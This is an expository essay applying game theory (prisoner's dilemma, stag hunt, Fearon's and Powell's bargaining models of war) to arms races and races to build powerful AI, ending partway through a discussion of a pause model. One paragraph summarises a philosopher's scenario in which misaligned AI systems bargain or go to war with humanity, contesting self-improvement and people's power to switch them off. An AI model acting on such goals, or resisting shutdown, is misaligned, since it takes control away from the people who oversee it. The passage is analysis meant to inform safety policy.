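# Commitment problems when one side deploys a dangerous technology and expects the other not to follow

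## The choice each side faces, and the terms needed to describe it

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both gain from an agreement but fail to make it because both know that one of them would later do better by breaking it. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain strikes, lawsuits and wars. It also applies to dangerous technologies, where the proposed agreement is usually mutual restraint, in which neither side deploys a certain weapon or system as long as the other does not.

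The simplest case has two rivals, one technology and no authority above them to enforce a promise. Hostile governments are often in this position because, unlike firms that sign a contract, they seldom have a court that both would obey. Each rival can deploy the technology, meaning put it into use, or hold back. A rival follows if it deploys in response to the other's deployment. Both would be safer if neither deployed, but even if both know this, one may deploy because it thinks the other cannot or will not follow, or because it does not believe the other's promise to hold back.

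### The payoff table

The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for the side named.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A deploys** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose sides A and B choose once, at the same time, so neither knows what the other will do. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by deploying. If B deploys, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by deploying. Deploying is better for A in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both deploy and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

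This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side ranks deploying alone as best, then mutual restraint, then mutual deployment, and holding back alone as worst. Any game with this ranking of outcomes is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its name comes from a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other.

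If the 5 is changed to a 2, a lone deployer gains less than it would have from mutual restraint. A still does better to deploy if B deploys, by 1 to 0, but now does better to hold back if B holds back, by 3 to 2. A therefore does best to match B's choice. Mutual restraint and mutual deployment are both equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. This game is called a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

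The change matters because trust can lead A to hold back in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. In the stag hunt, A's expected payoff is 3*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from deploying. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above one half. Below that, A will deploy even though it has no wish to take advantage of B, so distrust alone causes the failure. The threshold rises as the payoff from holding back alone gets worse. If that payoff were −10 instead of 0, A would need to be about 92 per cent sure that B would hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 3*q* from holding back and 1 + 4*q* from deploying. Deploying is better at every value of *q*, even when A is certain that B will hold back, because A then gets 5 rather than 3.

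Restraint can be worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma if each side can respond to the other's deployment. Suppose that the rivals face the same choice every year, that each can see what the other did the year before, and that each will deploy permanently once the other has deployed. A side that breaks the truce gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, whereas keeping the truce gives it 3 every year. After two years the totals are equal at 6, and after three years restraint is ahead by 9 to 7. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the contest is likely enough to continue, which with these numbers means at least an even chance each year of another year. The response must also be quick. If B takes two years to notice the deployment, A gets 10 before B responds, and restraint does not catch up until the fourth year.

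Inspection therefore has a different use in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it lets each side reply if the other defects, and it achieves nothing without that reply. In the stag hunt, it shows each side that the other is holding back, which is all either needs to know. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, even argues that a treaty in a stag hunt strictly speaking needs no enforcement once both sides are sure of each other, and that the hard part is making them sure.

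### Which game a rivalry resembles

The same weapon can create a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on whether the sides are deciding to build it or to use it. The post uses nuclear arms as its example. Suppose building them costs 1 and lets the builder take 2 from an unarmed rival. If only one side builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1 and they reach a standoff. The decision to build is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to use the weapons is a stag hunt if each side can strike back. The post assigns a payoff of 0 to peace, −2 to a first strike that meets retaliation, −4 to an exchange in which both strike, and −5 to being struck without having struck. Each side therefore prefers peace if it expects peace and prefers to strike if it expects a strike.

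A technology that may harm its own user can also turn a rivalry from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The post makes this argument about artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *D* the size of the loss if the winner loses control of its system, and *r* the probability that it does. Racing alone is worth (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*. If nobody racing is worth zero, racing alone is worse when *r* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). When *D* is nine times *W*, the game changes once the risk exceeds 10 per cent.

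The algebra is sound, but the result depends heavily on *W* and *D*, which nobody can measure. One reader of the post objected that a winner might value victory as much as it fears disaster, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. Each side also acts on its own decision-makers' estimates, whatever the true risk may be. A government that thinks the danger is slight will face a prisoner's dilemma while its more worried rival faces a stag hunt, and neither can see the other's calculations. Finally, each side might prefer a race to an outcome in which both abstain, which game theorists call deadlock. Deadlock involves no commitment problem, because there is no deal that both would want.

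### Promises and shifts in power

So far the two sides have chosen simultaneously. Now suppose that A chooses first and B chooses after seeing what A has done. The payoff of 5 is back in the table. If A holds back, B will deploy, because deploying gives it 5 and holding back gives it 3. If A deploys, B will deploy too. A can foresee this, so it deploys and both get 1. If B could commit to holding back whenever A does, A would get 3 by holding back and 1 by deploying. A would then hold back, and both would get 3 instead of 1.

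*Commitment Problems*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, distinguishes commitment problems, which a binding promise from one side would solve, from ordinary cases of mutual harm, in which everybody must be able to bind themselves before anybody gains. The slides give the civil wars that followed the Cold War as an example. With the Soviet Union gone, no outside power guaranteed the promises that majorities made to ethnic minorities, and some minorities fought rather than rely on them.

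A credible commitment is a promise or threat that the other side believes, because keeping it will be in the maker's interest when the time comes. People can sometimes create one by destroying their own alternatives. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a review of the economist's best-known book, gives the example of a parachutist who must meet a companion somewhere in the mountains. He breaks his radio so that it can send but not receive, which leaves the companion to do all the walking.

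Commitments are hardest to make credible when the balance of strength is about to change. A power shift is a foreseeable change in each side's chance of winning a fight. For example, if the larger of two groups in a divided country is consolidating its hold on the state, the smaller group would have a better chance in a war today than in a few years. The bargaining model of war, a standard account of why states fight even though fighting harms both, explains how such a shift affects a peace settlement.

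A preventive attack is made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The smaller group makes one if it rebels now because it fears what the larger group will do once secure. A pre-emptive attack is made out of fear that the rival is about to strike. Sidney Drell, a physicist who advised the American government on missile defence, gave an example in a 1987 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*). He said a country with a leaky missile shield might strike first in a crisis because the shield would cope better with a weakened retaliation than with a full attack. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. *Commitment Problems* uses "preemptive" for a war against a rival that is consolidating its power, which is preventive as defined here.

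### The fallacy of the last move

Under the reasoning above, a side may correctly foresee the other's reply and still deploy, because it expects the other to deploy whatever it does. A side may also deploy because it fails to foresee the reply. This mistake, believing that the other side will not respond to one's new weapon, is called the fallacy of the last move. In the table, a government that makes it compares 3 with 5 when it should compare 3 with 1.

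Drell used the phrase in conversation with a science writer, who recounts the exchange in Last Word on Nothing's *The Fallacy of the Last Move HA!*. Drell contrasted missile defence with the moon landing, because the moon could not put out decoys or run away from the astronauts. An opponent would respond to any American defence with countermeasures, which the Americans would then have to counter. The writer traced the phrase to Herbert York in 1969 but found no earlier use.

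York was a physicist and had been the Pentagon's first director of defence research and engineering. On 9 June 1969 he spoke for the Federation of American Scientists before a House subcommittee that was considering Safeguard, a planned system of interceptors to protect American missile silos. Supporters of such systems often said that they had no serious bearing on arms control because they were purely defensive. York (1969), in *York Testifies on ABM*, attributed this view to an error "which may be called" the fallacy of the last move, wording that suggests but does not prove that he was coining the term. He replied that the supporters would be right only if deploying Safeguard were the last thing either side ever did. He pointed out that in the 1960s Soviet talk of defending Moscow had led to American missiles with several warheads, which had led in turn to an American demand for defences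 of its own.

York also explained how doubt about whether a weapon works can push both sides to add weapons. Soviet planners could not know whether Safeguard would work, so they would prudently assume that it would and build up their offensive forces. American planners, equally unsure, would assume that it would not and look for another way to protect their missiles. Twenty years later, York was still making this argument, now against President Reagan's plan for a shield in space. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, called the idea of a last move in a technological arms race a "patent fallacy".

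That is too strong as a general rule. A lead of several years may be worth having even if the rival eventually catches up, as the case of the two-year delay showed, and some rivals lack the means to follow. The fallacy is leaving the rival's reply out of the calculation. *The enemy gets the last hit* explains to beginners the chess rule against the same mistake, which is to always end a calculation after the opponent's move.

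Once the second side has deployed in reply, the two may be in lock-in, the state in which both have deployed, both would prefer that neither had, and neither will withdraw first. In the table both then get 1, and a side that withdraws alone drops to 0. This holds whether the lone deployer's payoff is 5 or 2, so even rivals whose only problem was distrust can get stuck. In Drell's example from the 1970s, a treaty limiting missile defences removed the original reason for missiles with several warheads each (MIRVs), but "having started the MIRVs, we never stopped them". York (1970), in *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations*, described a "ratchet effect" in which each deployment of defences raises the number of offensive missiles the other side needs, and that number does not come down again.

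Several kinds of evidence bear on how often rivals get into this position and why. Historical records can show what officials expected when they deployed, but the order of events is a poor guide to motive. York told the Senate, for example, that the early work on missile defences and multiple warheads owed more to a contest among American designers than to Soviet provocation. Counts of preventive attacks can show how often power shifts end in violence, provided that they include the shifts during which nobody attacked. Laboratory experiments can fix the payoffs and vary one thing at a time, which separates fear from greed as archives cannot, but their subjects play for small sums and are not responsible for a country. In the AI rivalry, which is still in progress, the conduct of developers and governments can show what each party has promised, on what conditions, and in some cases what it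 did when keeping the promise began to hurt its interests.

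## Theory: why no promise can settle a coming shift in power

Fighting destroys lives, money and often part of the thing in dispute, so two rivals should be able to find a division that leaves both better off than a fight would. Yet wars still happen. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated the puzzle with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. The same reasoning works when the sides are unequal. If A would win with probability *p*, and a fight would cost A a fraction *a* of the prize and B a fraction *b*, then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

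Many familiar explanations of war, such as that a government expected to gain from it or that no world authority could prevent it, do not explain why the government turned down a settlement that would have given it more. Fearon accepted three explanations that do. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew how good their army had become, but the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and a detailed announcement might have spoiled the plan of attack. Another is that the prize cannot be divided, as in the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon found this less convincing, since governments can usually balance a deal with money or concessions on other issues.

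The remaining explanation, the commitment problem, is the one that applies to dangerous technologies. It can lead to war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and both agree on which settlements would be better than fighting.

### A worked example

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, reduced Fearon's argument to a two-stage game. A rising side and a declining side divide 10 tokens today and another 10 tomorrow. At each stage the rising side makes an offer, and the declining side either accepts it or fights. A fight costs each side 5 tokens and ends the game. The winner takes all 20 tokens, including any the rising side has already handed over. The declining side would win a fight today with probability 0.8, but a fight tomorrow with probability 0.3.

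We can solve the game by starting with tomorrow, when fighting would be worth 20 × 0.3 − 5 = 1 token to the declining side. If that side has already received more than 1 token, it will accept an offer of nothing tomorrow, because fighting would risk today's tokens for a smaller expected return. The rising side knows this and will offer nothing. It may promise today to offer more, but the declining side can do the same calculation and will not believe the promise. The rising side can therefore credibly give at most the 10 tokens available today. Fighting today is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining side, so it fights even if the rising side offers all 10.

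Fighting destroys 10 of the 20 tokens and leaves the rising side with an expected 20 × 0.2 − 5 = −1. Both sides would have preferred a division of 12 tokens to the declining side and 8 to the rising side, but at least 2 of those 12 would have had to come tomorrow, when the rising side could break its promise to hand them over. If a court could enforce that promise, the rising side could offer 11 in total, say 6 today and 5 tomorrow. The declining side would do as well as by fighting, and the rising side would keep 9 instead of losing 1. In this game, the whole benefit of a binding promise, 10 tokens, goes to the side that is about to become strong.

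If the declining side's chance of winning today is 0.7 instead of 0.8, a fight is worth 20 × 0.7 − 5 = 9 to it. The rising side can hand over 9 of today's 10 tokens, offer nothing tomorrow and end with 11. It still can't make a credible promise about tomorrow, but peace holds because today's payment is enough.

Let *P* be the declining side's chance of winning today and *C* the cost of a fight to each side, measured in units of one day's prize. In general, the declining side fights if 2*P* − *C* is greater than 1. When a fight costs half a day's prize, as above, it fights if its chance of winning is greater than 0.75. A lower cost reduces this threshold and a higher cost raises it, as two further versions of the game show.

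| Declining side's chance today | Cost of a fight to each side | Value of fighting today | Most it can get by peace | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 10 | Fight |
| 0.7 | 5 | 9 | 10 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 9 | 7 | 10 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 1 | 15 | 10 | Fight |

The rule assumes that the declining side's chance tomorrow will be below one half. The exact value doesn't matter, because at any chance below one half, the declining side will get at most one day's prize in total from peace.

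Abbink and colleagues let only the declining side start a fight, which rules out pre-emptive attacks. The declining side fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger", a phrase they take from Fearon. Their rule that a fight tomorrow cancels today's payment looks more artificial, but the result with these numbers does not depend on it. A fight over tomorrow's 10 tokens alone would be worth 10 × 0.3 − 5 = −2 to the declining side, so it would still accept an offer of nothing.

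### One cause behind several kinds of failure

Fearon treated preventive attacks, pre-emptive attacks and quarrels over strategic territory as three separate commitment problems, and he did not count indivisible prizes as one. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid power shifts lie behind all three, and that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem too. He had already found the same pattern in other scholars' models of coups and long civil wars.

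His general argument starts with a side that is weak now but will soon be strong. To avoid a war, it must satisfy its rival immediately. It can offer whatever there is to divide today and promise a share in later years, but the rival will believe that promise only up to a point, because the rising side, once strong, will never settle for less than it could take by force. If today's offer and the believable part of the promise are together worth less than what the rival could take by force now, the rival fights.

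When both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition is that the declining side fights if *s*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where *d* is the fraction of what is in dispute that war would destroy and *s* is the coming increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of what is in dispute, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

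Pre-emptive attacks fit the pattern because, when striking first is a great advantage, a side that chooses to talk shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition made restraint worthwhile in the yearly version of the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not help the gunslingers because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. Fearon doubted that this fear has often caused a war by itself. Europe's leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that such an advantage makes other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would keep.

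Strategic territory raises a similar problem, because a government that gives it up will be weaker in later negotiations. Powell's examples are the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. In an earlier model of Fearon's, such disputes do not lead to war if each concession shifts the balance of strength only slightly. The stronger side keeps taking small pieces, and the other never finds it worthwhile to resist. War breaks out only if one piece shifts the balance sharply, for example because it contains a mountain pass. Powell calculated that this shift has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), the same threshold as for a preventive attack.

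The commitment problem is less obvious when the prize cannot be divided. Suppose two countries claim an island that they cannot split, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy a fifth of its value. War is worth 0.4 of the island to each of them. A coin toss would be worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer it to fighting. But the loser of the toss can still go to war rather than give up its claim. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves two firms the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court.

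Powell also disputed the common view that wars mostly result from mistakes about the other side's strength or resolve. If they did, rivals would become less likely to fight as they learned more about each other. He pointed out that Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, and that civil wars often continue for years after both armies know each other well. The 1939 example is debatable, and Powell conceded that German doubts about British resolve also fit the events of that summer. But the argument doesn't depend on that example. Inspectors can give each side better information, but if they only confirm that power is about to shift, the declining side has a reason to attack.

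### Why a new technology can be such a shift

Economic growth usually changes the balance of power between two countries slowly, so the change in any one year is small compared with the losses from a war. A weapon that works only once it is finished can change the balance all at once. Its builders may also need years to finish it, so a watchful rival can learn of the project and knows that any attack to stop it must come before the weapon is ready. The rival may lose little by attacking during those years, even if a war afterwards would be terrible. In the two-stage game, the losses from fighting today, rather than those from a later war, determine whether the rival attacks.

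The side acquiring the technology has few ways to ease this fear through bargaining. It can promise never to use its new strength to extract concessions, but the two-stage game shows that the rival cannot rely on a promise about future behaviour. It can make concessions now, but only out of what it already has, which may be too little. It can offer to stop the programme, which would work if the rival could verify the halt and if restarting would take long enough for the rival to respond. But it would then have given up the technology, and any compromise that lets part of the programme continue also lets part of the power shift happen. Sharing the technology would keep the two sides level, but both would then deploy it.

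Declarations of peaceful intent do not help either, at least in Fearon's model. He assumed that each side understands the other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. The commitment problem arises as long as the declining side expects a stronger rival to bargain as stronger parties generally do, even if it does not believe that rival is unusually aggressive.

A government may also consider attacking a rival it expects to be able to deter forever, if deterrence is expensive enough. Powell treated this as a separate mechanism and gave the example of President Eisenhower, who wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 about the Soviet Union's growing nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack by staying ready to inflict the greater loss. But he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would lead to either war or some form of dictatorship, and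 he wondered whether the country would then have a duty to start the war at the best moment. The United States never did, but his letter shows that successful deterrence does not remove the temptation to attack. A technology that forces both sides to spend more on their defences every year increases that temptation.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applied the bargaining model to a conflict in which AI systems are themselves one of the parties. He assumed that the systems have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, have roughly human-level power and can act together to some degree, and that both sides behave more or less rationally. Humanity is then the declining side. Developers make AI systems more capable by adding data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and the systems may come to improve themselves, so any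 settlement they accepted today would have to bind them later, when they were stronger. The two sides would probably dispute whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may switch them off. Both issues resemble the mountain pass, since a concession on either would change the balance of power. Goldstein therefore proposed limits on the growth of AI capabilities and on the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. His argument depends on the assumption that the goals conflict, and it doesn't establish how gains in capability translate into power. As he pointed out, there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war, so neither side can tell from rising scores how large the power shift will be.

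### A long future helps enforcement and hinders agreement

The yearly version of the prisoner's dilemma suggests that restraint becomes easier the longer two rivals expect to face each other. But two governments have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it. An arms treaty could set many different ceilings, and each side will prefer those that favour it. A table with two choices for each side, deploy or hold back, leaves this stage out. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, included it by having the two sides first bargain over terms and then enforce them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A long future still makes cheating less attractive, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms, because both will live with the terms for longer.

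Suppose there are two possible treaties, one giving A a payoff of 4 a year and B 2, the other giving A 2 and B 4. Without a treaty, each gets 1. B can accept the worse treaty now or hold out for the better one. If the rivalry will last three years, B gains by holding out if A gives way after one year, but not if A takes two. If it will last twenty years, B gains even if A takes thirteen. A can make the same calculation, and while both hold out there is no treaty. Fearon suggested that this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories based only on the danger of cheating. If he is right, two governments can fail to agree on restraint even though each would trust the other to keep an agreement.

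In Fearon's model of preventive war, the more a declining side cares about later years, the more willing it is to attack, because it loses more by letting its rival grow strong. Patience can therefore destroy restraint when the rivals' relative strength is changing, even though it supports restraint when their strength is stable.

### Where the model is too simple

In the two-stage game, both sides know that the declining side's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and they know when. Governments facing a new technology seldom know the size or timing of the shift, and may not even know whether the technology will work, as York said of Safeguard. A government may fail to notice a programme that would have justified an attack, or attack to stop one that would have failed anyway. Both sides can also influence the size and timing of the shift. The rising side can slow its programme, hide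 it, or speed it up to shorten the dangerous period. The declining side can build the technology too or look for allies, whereas in the game it can only accept the shift or fight.

The game also treats each country as a single person. Fearon set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm, although he thought such leaders very important in practice. Powell showed how they might fit into the theory. If a ruling group would be more likely to stay in power after a victory than after a settlement, it may fight even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. A rival faction could prevent this by promising the rulers a large enough share after they lost office, but once in office it would have no reason to keep that promise.

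Finally, the model's predictions are too sharp. With a fighting cost of 5, it predicts that a declining side will always attack if its chance of winning is 0.76 and never attack if it is 0.74. Real decisions are less clear-cut, and when Abbink and colleagues had students play the game, the results differed far less between versions than the model predicts. One possible reason is caution. The declining side's expected 11 tokens from fighting combine a 0.8 chance of gaining 15 with a 0.2 chance of losing 5. A player or government that dislikes risk may well prefer a certain 10.

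*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon's 1995 article, takes the objection further. It accepts his conditions as necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient, and it compares explaining why a particular dispute ended in war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, a single attack or peaceful transition is weak evidence for or against the theory. Testing it requires checking whether preventive attacks are more frequent when a power shift is large and sudden than when it is small or slow.

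## Theory: deploying first, and why deployment is hard to undo

The declining side in Fearon's argument attacks because it fears being overtaken. A side that leads in a new technology must instead decide whether to deploy before its rival does. The payoffs are those of the first table: 3 each if both hold back, 5 for deploying alone, 0 for holding back alone and 1 each if both deploy. Suppose A decides first, each side can see what the other has done, and a side that held back at first can still deploy later.

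### Two guesses about the rival

A's best choice depends on two guesses about B. Redefine *q* as the chance that B follows if A deploys, and let *r* be the chance that B holds back if A does. Deploying gives A 5 if B does not follow and 1 if it does, for an average of 5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*. Holding back gives A 3 if B also holds back and 1 if B deploys, since A then follows, for an average of 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*. A therefore does better to deploy when *q* is below 1 − *r*/2.

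| Chance that B holds back if A does (*r*) | Value to A of holding back | A deploys if the chance that B follows (*q*) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Overconfidence and distrust can each lead a government to deploy first. A government that trusts its rival completely but gives it only a 30 per cent chance of following (*q* = 0.3) expects 3.8 from deploying and 3 from holding back. A government that puts the chance of following at 80 per cent but has little faith in the rival's restraint (*r* = 0.2) expects 1.8 from deploying and 1.4 from holding back. An outsider who sees only the deployment cannot tell which belief caused it, but the remedies differ. Proof that the rival can follow would dissuade the first government if it raised *q* above 0.5. The second government already expects the rival to follow, and would hold back if *r* rose above 0.4.

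A's guess about whether B will follow depends mainly on whether B can. Once A has deployed, B gets 1 by following and 0 by not following, so it will follow if it is able to. A can put *q* far below 1 only if it believes that B lacks the money, knowledge or time, or that following has a downside for B that the table leaves out. The guess about restraint also depends on what B expects A to do, because B has a reason to hold back only if it thinks A would follow its deployment, as in the yearly version of the game.

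If B's decision does not depend on A's, B deploys with the same probability in either case, so *q* equals 1 − *r*. This is below 1 − *r*/2 whenever *r* is above zero, so A deploys. Restraint is better for A only if A's deployment would raise the probability of B's deployment by more than *r*/2. For instance, if B would have a 20 per cent chance of deploying after A's restraint, its chance of deploying after A's deployment must be above 60 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country which races towards human-level AI makes its opponents likelier to race. This is a relevant objection to the view that racing is best whatever the rival does, but it succeeds only if the effect is large enough.

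The calculation also assumes that A loses nothing by following late. If A could not follow at all, holding back would be worth only 3*r*, and A would deploy whenever *r* was below one third, even if A were certain that B would follow. Distrust is therefore most dangerous when a side doubts that it could catch up.

### Why neither side withdraws

In lock-in, a side that withdraws alone sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Before the first deployment, a side that held back was guaranteed at least 1, because it could follow if the other deployed. A side that withdraws loses that guarantee until it can deploy again. If it can't redeploy in time, it should expect to gain from withdrawing only if the chance that the rival will also withdraw is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 5 by staying deployed and 3 by withdrawing, so it would rather stay unless it expects the first side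 to redeploy. In the stag hunt, the rival gets 3 by withdrawing and only 2 by staying, so one side could break the lock-in by withdrawing first. It may still not dare to if it doubts the rival's preferences or could not survive the time before the rival withdraws.

Dismantling the systems also does not return the two sides to where they started, because they keep the designs, the test results and the people who built them. A programme that first took ten years might take one the second time, which gives inspectors less time to notice. The same knowledge lets the other side respond faster, which makes cheating less attractive. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a cheat could gain something lasting before the other side responded.

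Verification also gets harder after deployment. Few governments would rely on a weapon that has never worked, so before the first success an inspector can look for tests, which are often conspicuous. Afterwards a side could keep a few working copies, and the inspector would have to establish that none exist. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) applies research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because openness conflicts with security. An inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance without making the inspected state much easier to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that meeting both requirements is hardest when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and when the economy and the armed forces already depend on it. By that standard, Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control military AI in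 general to fail. They are more hopeful about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. A project to build it would look different from most civilian work, and neither the economy nor the armed forces would depend on the system before it existed, although this second advantage would disappear once it was deployed.

Finally, people come to depend on a deployed system. Contractors have factories for it, officers command units that operate it, and specialists have spent their careers on it. All of them would lose if it were withdrawn, whereas the gain in safety would be spread across the whole population. These interests do not depend on having a rival, so they can keep a system in place after the original threat has gone. For example, the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union only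 4, yet by 1965 it had over 1,000 (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). The figures fit this explanation but do not establish it, since a wish to stay ahead would have had the same result.

### Races in which the technology may harm its owner

A side hurrying to deploy a technology that could harm its own user, such as an engineered pathogen or a powerful AI system, may skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation for several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise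 ends in a disaster for everybody. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is at its maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

What the teams know about one another changes how much safety they give up. If everybody's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to take more risk in order to overtake. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is therefore 70 per cent, while a lead of 1 or more lets the leader take every precaution. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. If no team knows even its own, none can tell whether cutting corners is necessary. With *μ* at 2, the formulas give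 these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Sharing information to build trust could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much luck affects who wins. The table suggests that knowing more about a rival is dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a version with two states, using a parameter for decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When luck matters a great deal, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because states that find themselves far apart compete less. When a small lead almost settles the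 race, public knowledge is more dangerous, because states that find themselves close together abandon safety. In one illustration, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research matures and the remaining steps become clear. If so, openness about capabilities helps most at the beginning and may be harmful near the end. They also found that the danger grows if the eventual loser runs risky tests too, because each state then benefits less from its own caution. But the states in their model, like the teams in the 2013 model, can choose only how carefully to race, not whether to race, so neither model can show when a state would rather hold back.

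The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states. Each has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and may gain a level in any period. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, until a state reaches the third level and the technology becomes safe. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1 and losing the race reduces it by less, so both states would rather lose than share in a disaster.

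Whether the state that is behind deploys early depends on how much it fears losing and how good its inferior technology is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard with a fair chance of winning deploys at once, before it understands what it has built, because it does not expect to win by waiting. This kind of race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance with less risk. A small lead can therefore be more dangerous than none, even though the leader does not want to be reckless.

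Stafford and colleagues also showed how safety research can backfire. In one simulation with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from each such deployment is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits as well, and if the laggard catches up, both use only the weaker version. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Once both states would deploy everything anyway, any further improvement lowers the total risk. The simulation suggests that safety research can backfire, but it is weaker evidence that any particular safety measure would, because real governments do not know these percentages.

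Most of these results still hold when the disaster harms only the side that caused it. Stafford and colleagues checked this for their own model, and two later papers, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), use a simple game with this kind of disaster. In every round, two companies each choose between a safe step, which advances them by 1, and an unsafe step, which advances them by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, and nine on average. At the end, a company that took unsafe steps may lose everything it has earned. In any single round, the unsafe step earns a company more whatever the other does, and two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones. Over a whole race, each company can expect to earn 59 if both always play safe. If both always play unsafe, each can expect 68 multiplied by its chance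 of escaping the loss, so both would be better off playing safe once the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13 per cent.

### When a government would rather pause

If a technology is dangerous enough to its owner, a government might hold back out of self-interest alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines when this would be true of superintelligence. In its model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. Their choices depend on four variables: the gap in capability between them, the advantage of winning (*W*, from 0 to 1), the harm from losing control of the system (*C*) and the uncertainty about what it would take to build one. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, and both states get −*C* in a catastrophe.

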